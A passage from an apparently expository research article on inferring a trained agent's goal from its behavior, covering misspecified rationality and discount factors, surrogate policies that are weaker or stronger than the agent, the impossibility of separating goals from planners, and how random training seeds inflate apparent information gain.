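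This result differs from the example, in which a beta of 10 led to goal B, because Skalse and Abate let the learner choose any reward function. A learner with too high a beta can then compensate by shrinking the reward. Goal A with all its rewards divided by ten makes the same predictions at a beta of 10 as the original goal A at a beta of 1. The short list in the example doesn't include this scaled-down version of A, so the learner chooses B, whose predictions are the closest available. Adding copies of each goal at several scales solves the problem and is equivalent to inferring beta.

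In an appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues work out how much a wrong beta costs when the learner goes on to use the reward in new environments. Their experts are maximum-entropy agents, whose behavior depends on the reward only through its product with beta. Someone who assumes the wrong beta therefore recovers the true reward multiplied by the ratio of the true beta to the assumed one. They prove that the resulting loss is at most

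(true beta / assumed beta − 1)² × C

where C depends on how strongly the expert's behavior responds to the size of its reward. Being off by 20% instead of 10% can thus cost four times as much. The loss appears in their guarantee as a constant added to the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more demonstrations while the constant stays.

The guarantee covers only small errors in beta. The rescaled reward has to lie within 1/R of the true one, where R is beta times a bound on the reward features times H(H + 1), and H is the number of steps in a run. The paper's experiments use a beta of 20, runs of 100 steps and features bounded by 1, so R is 202,000. For a reward of the largest size allowed, the assumed beta could then be off by only about five parts in a million. This is a worst-case condition, so the loss may well behave similarly for larger errors, but the proof doesn't cover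 them. The proof also excludes agents that act deterministically, because it relies on some randomness in the agent's behavior.

Errors in the discount factor or in the model of the environment can be worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. It proves that if the learner's discount factor or its probabilities for the outcomes of actions are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about outcome probabilities to any policy computed from optimal Q-values, which includes the slip model.

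This happens because some changes to a reward function leave behavior unchanged only at one particular discount factor. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel over a run, so an agent with discount factor γ behaves as before. If the learner assumes a slightly different γ, a small remainder is left at every step, and it can be arbitrarily large if Φ is large enough. A short list of simple goals is unlikely to include rewards with huge hidden terms like these, so the theorem is less worrying for goal tests than for open-ended inference.

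An experimenter who assumes the wrong discount factor can still predict the wrong behavior for an agent with the coin goal. Suppose the coin is four steps away by a route that the agent survives 80% of the time, or eight steps away by a safe one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky route is worth more (0.58, against 0.48 for the safe route). With 0.99, the safe route is worth more (0.93, against 0.78).

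Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the model's. They first prove that when actions are continuous, a very small model error can make the inferred reward badly wrong, whatever the assumed model and observations. Their proof constructs an agent whose behavior is altered at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident. They then prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the model's error if the agent's probabilities vary with the reward in a suitably regular way, called strong log-concavity.

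Their experiments agree with the second result. In one, they trained a policy to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and tried to infer the landing pad's position from the policy's behavior. They first modeled the player as near-optimal, then changed the model in steps to be closer to the trained policy, and their estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did. Skalse and Abate object that the theory requires a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

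The KL divergence also explains the error in Test Y. Bayes' rule eventually favors the listed goal with the smallest divergence. For the agent that slips, at a beta of 10, the divergence is 1.16 bits per run from goal A's predictions and 0.71 bits from goal B's. The divergence is large when a model gives a near-zero probability to something the agent does even occasionally, which is a good reason to keep beta moderate or to add a small slip probability to the Boltzmann formula.

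In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared learners that knew an agent's kind of irrationality with learners that always assumed a Boltzmann agent with a beta of 10. They used randomly generated environments and a driving task. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann agent hurt inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may go to a poor reward nearby because it doesn't see a better one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

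### Separating the goal from the irrationality

Even if beta can be inferred along with the goal, the whole noise model can't be inferred from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, meaning any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

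If an agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, at least three explanations fit equally well. It may have the right-end goal and plan competently. It may have the coin goal and a planner that makes it run right whatever its goal. Or it may want to avoid the right end and have a planner that always picks the worst policy for its goal. Further tests don't help, because each explanation can be extended to match whatever the agent does next. The usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is different, because observing the agent in enough different environments can largely remove it.

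When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running any pair that fits produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A planner that always returns the policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, needs only a few more lines than the policy, so it comes close to the minimum. They argue that a sensible account of an agent's goal and biases is more complex than that. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language and that the result fails in some contrived languages.

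Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward from behavior requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They suggest that people share such assumptions, since people often agree on when someone is being irrational. Considering only Boltzmann planners with a positive beta is one such assumption, so their result is compatible with inferring beta. This assumption excludes planners that ignore the reward or work against it. Bajgar and colleagues note that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning extends to cases where the model of the expert is only partly known. Skalse and Abate describe the impossibility result as depending on a preference for planners and rewards that are jointly simple, so a prior that gives more weight to competent planners would avoid it. Learning the planner from data with few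 assumptions is harder. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and others to learn people's biases from their behavior on several similar tasks. Shah and others concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

In goal tests, the assumption about how rationally the agent plans is built into the surrogate used to predict its behavior. The list of candidate goals excludes artificial rewards such as "do whatever the agent did", and using a competent surrogate rules out planners that work against the goal. If the agent plans badly in some systematic way, applying Bayes' rule will treat its planning errors as evidence about its goal.

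### How trained agents make mistakes

The impossibility result covers only what an observer can learn from behavior. An experimenter who trained the agent also knows the training algorithm, and some algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward, which pushes the agent toward the maximum-entropy policy at a known temperature. The agent may not reach that policy, so the bonus is a reason to start with the maximum-entropy model but isn't evidence that the model is right.

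There is little direct evidence on the noise of trained agents. Skalse and Abate point to detectable differences between human behavior and data generated from the standard models, but that evidence is about people. The closest result for trained agents comes from Brown and Young's maze experiments, because their scoring model treats a single choice as Boltzmann rationality does. But the scoring model's success at predicting the preferred object doesn't distinguish Boltzmann noise from slips, because the better action is more likely under both.

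An experimenter can test whether an agent is Boltzmann-rational or slips at random by finding situations where every candidate goal favors the same action but the gap in Q-values varies. A Boltzmann agent makes fewer mistakes as the gap widens, while an agent with random slips makes them at a constant rate. Many trained agents are neural networks that output action probabilities, so an experimenter with access to the network can read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from thousands of runs.

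## Surrogates weaker or stronger than the agent

A surrogate can also be wrong about the agent's skill. Skill determines the best the agent can do, and noise scatters its choices around that best. An agent with little noise but poor skill may turn toward the coin every time and still fall into the same pit in most runs. No value of beta describes that agent well, because a beta low enough to make the surrogate fall as often would also make it turn the wrong way at forks the agent gets right.

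### A coin behind a hard jump

Suppose the coin test has a hard jump in front of the coin. The surrogates still reach the coin in 90% of runs under the coin goal and 20% under the right-end goal. The real agent has the coin goal, but it is a worse jumper and reaches the coin in only 30% of runs. A single miss lowers the probability of the coin goal from 0.5 to 0.11. Repeating the test makes the error worse, because over ten runs the agent will typically reach the coin three times and miss it seven times, which favors the right-end goal by about 23,000 to 1.

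With accurate predictions, the same ten runs would be evidence for the true goal. Suppose an equally clumsy agent with the right-end goal reaches the coin by accident in 6.7% of runs, a third as often as its surrogate does. One miss then lowers the probability of the coin goal only to 0.43, and the ten runs together favor the coin goal by 12 to 1.

Using the strong surrogates also overestimates the test's expected information gain, giving 0.397 bits when the true figure is 0.07 bits.

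Part of the trouble is that the test records only whether the agent gets the coin. The agent chooses a branch before it jumps, so that choice doesn't depend on jumping skill in the same way. If an agent with the coin goal turns toward the coin 95% of the time and an agent with the right-end goal does so 25% of the time, the choice of branch alone gives 0.42 bits.

This only works if the agent attempts things it is bad at. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem using an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but to the blue star when the orange route is just as long but harder to work out. A Boltzmann model can't account for this change, because its predictions depend on the true value of each action and not on how hard that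 value is to find.

### Strategies the surrogate misses

A surrogate that is too weak causes the opposite problem. If neither surrogate can clear the jump, both goals predict a miss in every run, so the expected information gain is 0 and the experimenter discards the test. For an agent that can jump well, the expected gain would have been 0.397 bits. If the experimenter runs the test anyway and the agent gets the coin, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, because both goals assigned that result a probability of 0. Adding a 1% chance of success to both predictions avoids this, but it leaves the two goals equally likely after a result that should have raised the probability of the coin goal to 0.82.

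A weak surrogate can also lead the experimenter to infer the wrong goal. For example, a high ledge might be an easy route to the right end and also the quickest route to the coin, but only for an agent that can make a difficult leap. The weak surrogate for the coin goal can't make the leap, so it walks along the ground, while the surrogate for the right-end goal takes the ledge. A skilled agent with the coin goal also takes the ledge, so the experimenter counts its first steps as evidence that it wants the right end.

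Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study both kinds of error as mistakes about which options an agent had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because he notices only its flashy packaging. An observer who assumes that he also considered the cheaper pack infers that he likes flashy packaging and high prices. An observer whose surrogate is too strong makes the same mistake by assuming the agent had options that it didn't really have.

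In one set of experiments, a simulated person chose the best available route through each of four grids with patches of lava, and an observer with a wrong list of the available routes inferred the person's rewards from those choices. The observer tended to be overconfident when its list was too short and underconfident when it was too long. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. Losses were by far the largest when the person couldn't take the best route and the person's and observer's lists each contained routes that the other lacked. In the worst case, the person chose the route that was worst under the true reward among those on the observer's list, so the observer moved toward the opposite reward.

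Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors in the two directions cancel on average if they are equally likely and the person would choose the same route from either list. The second condition matters more for goal tests. Crediting an agent with a skill it lacks does little harm if the agent wouldn't have used it, but in the jump example an agent with the coin goal would need the missing skill. The tendency toward underconfidence is also little reassurance, because the observer saw only one choice per grid, while the ten runs at the jump produced near-certainty in the wrong goal.

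### A language model compared with an optimal policy

The strongest possible surrogate is an optimal policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a real agent falls short of one. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. The search algorithm A* supplied the optimal moves.

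| Grids | Share of the agent's moves that were optimal |
|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% |
| No inner walls | 100% |
| Medium density (0.4) | 88.9% |
| Maze with no loops | 66.6% |

The prompt gave the agent the same goal in every maze, yet a third of its moves in the hardest mazes were wrong. An experimenter who used the optimal policy as a surrogate would have to attribute those moves to noise or to a different goal. A single noise level doesn't fit, because the error rate ranges from zero to a third depending on the maze.

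Some of the model's wrong moves may come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, then computed the optimal moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure probably overstates this share. Two of the four directions often lead closer to a target, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on an inaccurate map. The best probes also identified only about three-quarters of the squares correctly, and the researchers have not yet shown that the represented map causes the moves.

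Other errors look more like the effect of a second goal. In one set of grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one held a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If "collect keys" were a candidate goal, these runs would be evidence for it, and it isn't obvious that this would be a mistake.

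When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, the agent doubled back needlessly and walked into known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. They left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether such failures reflected a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

### Measuring skill first

One remedy is to measure the agent's skill in tests where all the candidate goals require the same behavior. In CoinRun, the experimenter can put the hard jump in an ordinary level with the coin at the right end. The agent then has to make the jump under either goal, so its success rate is evidence about skill alone. If the true success rate is 30%, thirty runs would estimate it with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct the prediction of 90%.

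The agent's measured skill has to carry over to the test. In the grid-world results, reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to the agent's performance. Skill measured on one layout therefore seems to apply to others of equal difficulty, at least for this agent.

Carrying skill over from a short task to a long one is harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models use their abilities toward a goal in the prompt. Their score is

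goal-directedness = (agent's average result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully, even if they are limited, and 0 means that it does no better than choosing actions at random.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the height, so a good estimate required several measurements. The researchers first measured the model's skill by having it estimate one block's height as a separate task and recording its errors. They then simulated a surrogate with the same skill, a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

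Two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model's measuring errors would shorten its tower by 0.2 cm, the simulated builder reaches 16.8 cm. A model that actually builds a 16.4 cm tower scores (16.4 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.78.

Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. The longer context didn't explain the drop, and telling a model to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap. Newer models may well do better, but even a surrogate built from an agent's measured skills can still be stronger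 than the agent, because agents don't always use the skills they have.

The method can also underestimate skill if agents try less hard on the small tasks than on the large one. A score above 1 shows that this has happened. It also needs a task that divides cleanly into parts, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring early for that reason, and the score would look the same as if the model lacked effort.

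### Planning with a limited search budget

Another remedy is to give the surrogate a limit on how much it can think. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again:

1. The agent draws a random budget, the number of states it may examine.
2. It searches from its current state, usually examining the states that seem closest to the goal first.
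3. When the budget runs out, it heads for the last state it examined.
4. It makes a new plan when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

This model can explain failures that an optimal planner cannot. In one of their mazes, an agent needs several keys to reach a blue gem. It uses its first key on a nearby door without collecting the other two it needs, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. An optimal agent that wanted the blue gem would never do this, but a shortsighted one might, and the method correctly infers that the blue gem is the agent's goal. The plan-cost formula of Ramírez and Geffner fails in such cases because it assumes that the agent can always reach its goal.

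The method also needs less computation because it extends its plans only as new actions come in. With three possible gems, it took 0.86 seconds per step. A method that computed a Boltzmann policy for each gem took 154 seconds per step and hit its limit before it finished planning. An experimenter choosing a test has no actions to follow yet and must run the limited planner forward many times for each goal, so the reduction in computation would be smaller.

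Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong budget. They kept the assumed budget at about 38 states on average and varied the agent. The table shows how often the true goal was rated most likely after three-quarters of each run.

| Agent | Gems (3 goals) | Block Words (5 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller budget (about 8 states) | 53% | 70% |
| Budget as assumed | 73% | 87% |
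| Optimal | 80% | 80% |

The method lost the most accuracy when the agent was weaker than the surrogate, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that erratic behavior is harder to interpret even with the right model. A surrogate weaker than the agent reduced accuracy only slightly, probably because a better planner in these environments takes a more direct version of the same route. A better planner would not take the same route where extra skill makes a different strategy possible, as with the ledge.

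An experimenter who doesn't know the agent's budget can infer it along with the goal, as Jacob and colleagues do. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower search, so one run of their method at the largest budget also gives predictions for all the smaller ones. In tests on simulated agents with search depths from 1 to 20 in mazes with five exits, their model predicted the agent's next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model may have been a poor competitor, since guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. The simulated agents also followed the same rule that Jacob and colleagues' model assumed. On human chess games, the inferred budgets rose with the players' strength and thinking time, but the model's accuracy was 44.2%, only slightly above the 43.8% of a model that fitted a different search setting.

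A single test is less informative when the budget must be inferred along with the goal. Suppose an agent prefers either an orange or a blue star and has either a small or a large budget, with all four combinations equally likely. In a maze where the orange star is hard to find, an agent with a small budget goes to the blue star whichever it prefers. Going to the blue star therefore rules out only the combination of a preference for orange and a large budget, and the probability that the agent prefers blue rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. A second maze in which both stars are easy to find would show which one the agent prefers.

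A search budget models limits on planning, not execution. It can represent an agent that fails to find the route to the coin, but not one that finds the route and mistimes the jump. It also assumes that the agent searches, which may not be true of a trained network.

### Weakening a surrogate, and agents that no surrogate can match

If the surrogate is too strong, the experimenter can make it worse by stopping its training early, cutting its search or adding errors at the jump. The weakened surrogate has to match the agent's success rate on each kind of obstacle, not just overall, which again requires measuring the agent's skill separately. Suppose the agent clears every easy jump and 20% of hard ones, while a half-trained surrogate clears 60% of both. On a set with equal numbers of each, both succeed 60% of the time, but the surrogate's success rate is wrong for both easy and hard jumps.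 The experimenter must also weaken the surrogates for all the goals, or their predictions will differ for reasons unrelated to the goals.

None of these remedies helps when the agent is better than every available surrogate. Weakening a surrogate widens the gap, and a larger search budget helps only if a planner that is practical to run can find what the agent finds. The experimenter can measure how often the agent gets past an obstacle and, for a yes-or-no outcome, put that success rate into the formula. But the rate doesn't show what the agent would do with its skill under each of the other goals.

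A trajectory that the surrogates can produce only through rare mistakes has a tiny probability under every goal, and Bayes' rule still compares those probabilities. If the coin surrogate gives it one chance in a million and the right-end surrogate one in a hundred million, the evidence favors the coin goal by 100 to 1, though both figures depend entirely on how the experimenter modeled those mistakes. Freedman and colleagues recommend that an observer who sees a choice it believed impossible fall back on a safe default behavior. In a goal test, the equivalent is to discard the update. A goal-directedness score above 1 is a similar warning. Both signs show that the surrogate is too weak but don't provide a better one.

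The obvious choice for a surrogate as skilled as the agent is the agent's underlying model, prompted with a different goal, though a prompt may not bring out everything the model can do. If no equally skilled surrogate is available, the experimenter can use tests so easy that extra skill makes no difference, such as a plain fork with the coin on one side.

### Can behavior separate goals from abilities?

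All of these remedies assume that having a goal and being able to reach it are separate facts about an agent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that we can always tell the two apart from behavior. They criticize a definition by which a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts its behavior. A stone in a maze with some cheese can't move, so it behaves exactly as it would if it wanted the cheese. Likewise, a mouse near a black hole ends up in the hole whichever way it runs, so its behavior perfectly fits the goal of reaching the hole.

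Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle such cases, because it compares an agent only with what its abilities allow. For the stone, the best result and the random result are the same, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This seems right, and the corresponding rule for goal tests is to ignore any test in which the agent is able to do only one thing.

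Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is the more general version of the objection, because a skill limit is one kind of planner. An agent that always runs right may have the goal of reaching the right end, or it may be unable to do anything else.

To choose between these explanations, the experimenter has to assume that skill doesn't depend on the goal, so that an agent able to make a jump for one reason can make it for another. There must also be a test that requires the skill under every candidate goal. Such a test exists for the hard jump but not for turning back, because CoinRun's training levels give an agent little reason to learn to go left. The standard agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall could therefore be a coin-seeking agent that never learned to turn around.

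More training would not settle the matter. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' further training on the reward "get the coin" made the agent better at collecting randomly placed coins, but it would have improved in the same way whether it had gained a new skill or a new goal. The two explanations predict the same behavior while the agent can't turn back, but different behavior once it learns to turn back for some other reason. An experimenter who cares about that later behavior needs to list both, as two combinations of a goal and a skill level, each with its own surrogate.

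## Different policies trained on the same reward

Even a surrogate as skilled as the agent can behave differently, because reinforcement learning rarely produces the same policy twice. Two surrogates trained on the same candidate reward can earn the same reward and still take different branches at a fork. An experimenter who trains only one surrogate per goal may mistake a chance result of training for a difference between the goals.

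### Why two training runs differ

To train a surrogate, the experimenter starts with a neural network with random weights. The network acts in a batch of generated levels, sampling each action from its current probabilities, and the candidate reward function scores the results. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely and repeats the process with new levels. Brown and Young trained their maze agents for 3 million steps per goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the initial weights, the levels and the sampled actions.

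Seeds matter partly because a goal can have several optimal policies, which may visit different states or take different actions, as *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes. For example, going around an obstacle on the left may be exactly as good as going around it on the right. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated robots learned to insert a peg into a hole. Only some seeds produced a policy that turned the peg around by dropping it above the hole and catching it.

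Small errors in learned Q-values also make policies differ between runs. Suppose two branches are equally good, but one run overestimates the left branch by 0.05 and another overestimates the right branch by 0.05. At a beta of 100, the first agent goes left with probability 0.993 and the second with probability 0.007. At a beta of 1, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the KL divergence between two Boltzmann policies stays small if beta is small compared with the inverse of the gap between their Q-values. They also measured the divergence between policies from 10 seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Standard algorithms earned high rewards, but their policies differed greatly between seeds. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy started with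 a small hop, another walked at first, and a third went from a medium hop into a larger jump.

Training shapes a policy's behavior only in the states that the policy visits. In other states, its action probabilities are a by-product of what it learned and can depend heavily on the random seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) analyzes a simple model of a very wide network in which any two random initializations give indistinguishable errors on data like the training data, but can give different errors once the data shift. Goal tests put an agent in unfamiliar situations, so they are likely to expose such differences.

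Researchers have known about this sensitivity since at least 2018, when, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Henderson and colleagues ran five algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, changed only the seed, and got learning curves that didn't overlap. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times on each of two rewards. The resulting behavior scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under one reward and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the other. The variation between runs exceeded the difference between the rewards, although three runs per reward give only a rough idea of either. Brown and Young used a single seed for each of their training pipelines, so their results can't show how much a second run would have changed an agent's preferences.

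In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, and then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went to the line and others to the gem, and most still navigated well. The difference seems to come from which color channel of the image each agent relies on. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel, so a network can learn to find it through either. Agents that rely on green prefer the green line, and those that rely on red prefer the gem.

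### Surrogates that learn the wrong goal

These agents all had the same reward, but some behaved as if they wanted lines and others as if they wanted yellow things. A surrogate trained on a candidate reward can therefore end up with a different goal, just as the CoinRun agent did. If an experimenter trains the coin surrogate on ordinary CoinRun levels, it will probably learn to run right, like the right-end surrogate, and the coin test will seem unable to distinguish the two goals.

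A candidate goal is a claim about what the agent pursues, so its surrogate has to pursue that goal in the proposed test. Training the surrogate on situations like the test helps ensure that it does. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents rewarded for finding cheese kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. An experimenter who knows the test can train only on levels like it. It's better to vary their layouts, because a surrogate that has practiced on the exact test may know shortcuts that the agent would miss on its first visit.

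The thresholds matter more when one surrogate has to cover many tests. Suppose it trains on an even mix of 500 proposed tests, and only two of them distinguish the candidate goal from another goal that fits the reward on the rest. Those two tests make up 0.4% of training, which may be too little for the surrogate to learn the candidate goal instead of the other one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address rare levels with a second algorithm that favors levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Agents trained this way learned to find the cheese even though it was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable reward was wrong. It worked well when a solver computed that reward exactly, which an experimenter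 can also do in a small enough maze.

The candidate reward is known, so the experimenter can easily check each surrogate by comparing its reward in the test with the best achievable reward. A coin surrogate that runs past the coin, for example, earns nothing in the coin test. This comparison exposes such failures before they affect any prediction, but it can't catch a surrogate that earns the full reward by an unusual route.

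Retraining one surrogate for each candidate goal in turn saves computing, but the surrogate can keep part of an earlier goal. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, the agents still valued features of the first object, even features the second one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. A surrogate first trained to seek coins may therefore still be drawn to them after it is retrained for another goal.

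### The policy as a second unknown

Even surrogates that pass the check may behave differently from one another. Like beta, the agent's policy is therefore a second unknown alongside the goal. Statisticians call such an unknown a nuisance parameter: it affects the data, but it isn't what the experiment is meant to find. The same remedy applies, so the predicted behavior for a goal is an average over all the policies that training on it could produce:

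P(trajectory | goal, test) = Σ P(policy | goal) × P(trajectory | policy, test)

For each candidate goal, the predictions of the agent's behavior are averaged over policies, and these averages go into the usual formula for expected information gain. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) calls the result the expected target information gain.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely and a test offers one choice between left and right. Each trained policy is deterministic, but 60% of the training seeds for goal A produce a policy that goes left, compared with 40% for goal B. The pooled probability of going left is 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit before conditioning on the goal and 0.97 bits after. The expected information gain is therefore only 0.03 bits, and the test barely helps distinguish the two goals.

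An experimenter with one seed per goal sees something else:

| Surrogate for A | Surrogate for B | How often | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 36% | 1 bit |
| Right | Left | 16% | 1 bit |
| Same choice as B's | Same choice as A's | 48% | 0 bits |

The pair disagrees 52% of the time, and when it does, the test appears to identify the goal with certainty. The average apparent information gain is 0.52 bits, about 18 times the true gain.

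The error also affects how the experimenter interprets the result. If the surrogates went left for A and right for B, and the agent goes left, the experimenter concludes that the agent certainly has goal A, when the correct probability is 60%. If the surrogates went right for A and left for B, the experimenter who sees the agent go left is instead certain that it has goal B. Over all pairs of surrogates that go in different directions, the experimenter's conclusion is right 54% of the time.

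Comparing a single pair of policies, one trained on each goal, can also make a good test appear useless. If 90% of seeds for A and 10% of seeds for B produce a policy that goes left, the true information gain is 0.53 bits, but the two policies in a random pair make the same choice 18% of the time.

### Why repeating the test doesn't help

In the 60/40 test, an agent that goes left once will go left every time, because each run uses the same policy. An experimenter who treats ten runs to the left as independent evidence multiplies together ten factors of 1.5 and gets odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of goal A. The correct odds after ten runs are still 1.5 to 1.

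Multiplying the probabilities of separate runs is valid only for a given policy. The average over policies has to come afterwards:

P(all runs | goal) = Σ P(policy | goal) × P(run 1 | policy) × P(run 2 | policy) × …

Repetition does help when a policy acts randomly. Suppose each policy follows its usual choice in only 90% of runs. One run then gives 0.019 bits of information about the goal. More runs make it clearer which choice is the usual one, but together they can never give more than the original 0.03 bits.

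Robot experiments show variation both between repeated tests of one policy and between policies trained with different seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies for a robot arm by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the results of both methods depend on the seed. Each policy was tested twice on the same ten placements. Across 12 such pairs of tests, the number of successes differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and the outcome changed for 40 of the 120 placements. With 100 demonstrations, the policy from one seed succeeded 6 times out of 10, while the policy from another failed all ten times, and failed all ten again when retested. More repetitions would average out the variation between tests of one policy but wouldn't remove the difference between seeds.

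Different tests are more useful than repeated ones. If the agent faced ten different forks, each with a 60/40 split, and its habits at each fork were unrelated, going A's usual way at all ten would justify odds of 58 to 1 for A. But habits are often related. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's preference between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between a red line and a yellow gem. The experimenter should therefore run the same surrogates in every test, multiply each surrogate's probabilities across the tests, and then average the products.

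Keeping track of individual surrogates can also reveal tests that are informative only in combination. Suppose half the policies for each goal find objects through the red channel and half through the green one. In some test, red-channel policies with goal A and green-channel policies with goal B go left, and the rest go right. Half the policies for each goal go left, so the test alone gives no information about the goal. If an earlier test has shown which channel the agent uses, the same test gives a full bit.

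### How many seeds, and at what cost

The obvious way to estimate the average over policies is to train an ensemble of several surrogates per goal that differ only in their seeds. Each training run took about 40 GPU minutes on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze and about 40 GPU hours on the original maze. The table uses these training times for 20 candidate goals, assuming that each surrogate can be reused in every test. The middle columns refer to the 60/40 test.

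| Seeds per goal | Chance that the goals seem perfectly separated | Average estimated gain (true gain 0.03) | GPU hours, simplified maze | GPU hours, original maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.52 | 13 | 800 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.12 | 67 | 4,000 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.07 | 133 | 8,000 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.03 | 1,333 | 80,000 |

Five seeds are enough to prevent the worst mistake. Measuring the small gain accurately takes about a hundred, but an experimenter rarely needs that accuracy for a poor test. If every test needs its own surrogates, training them takes much more compute. Ten seeds for each of 20 goals in each of 500 tests would take about 67,000 GPU hours, more than seven years on one GPU, even in the simplified maze.

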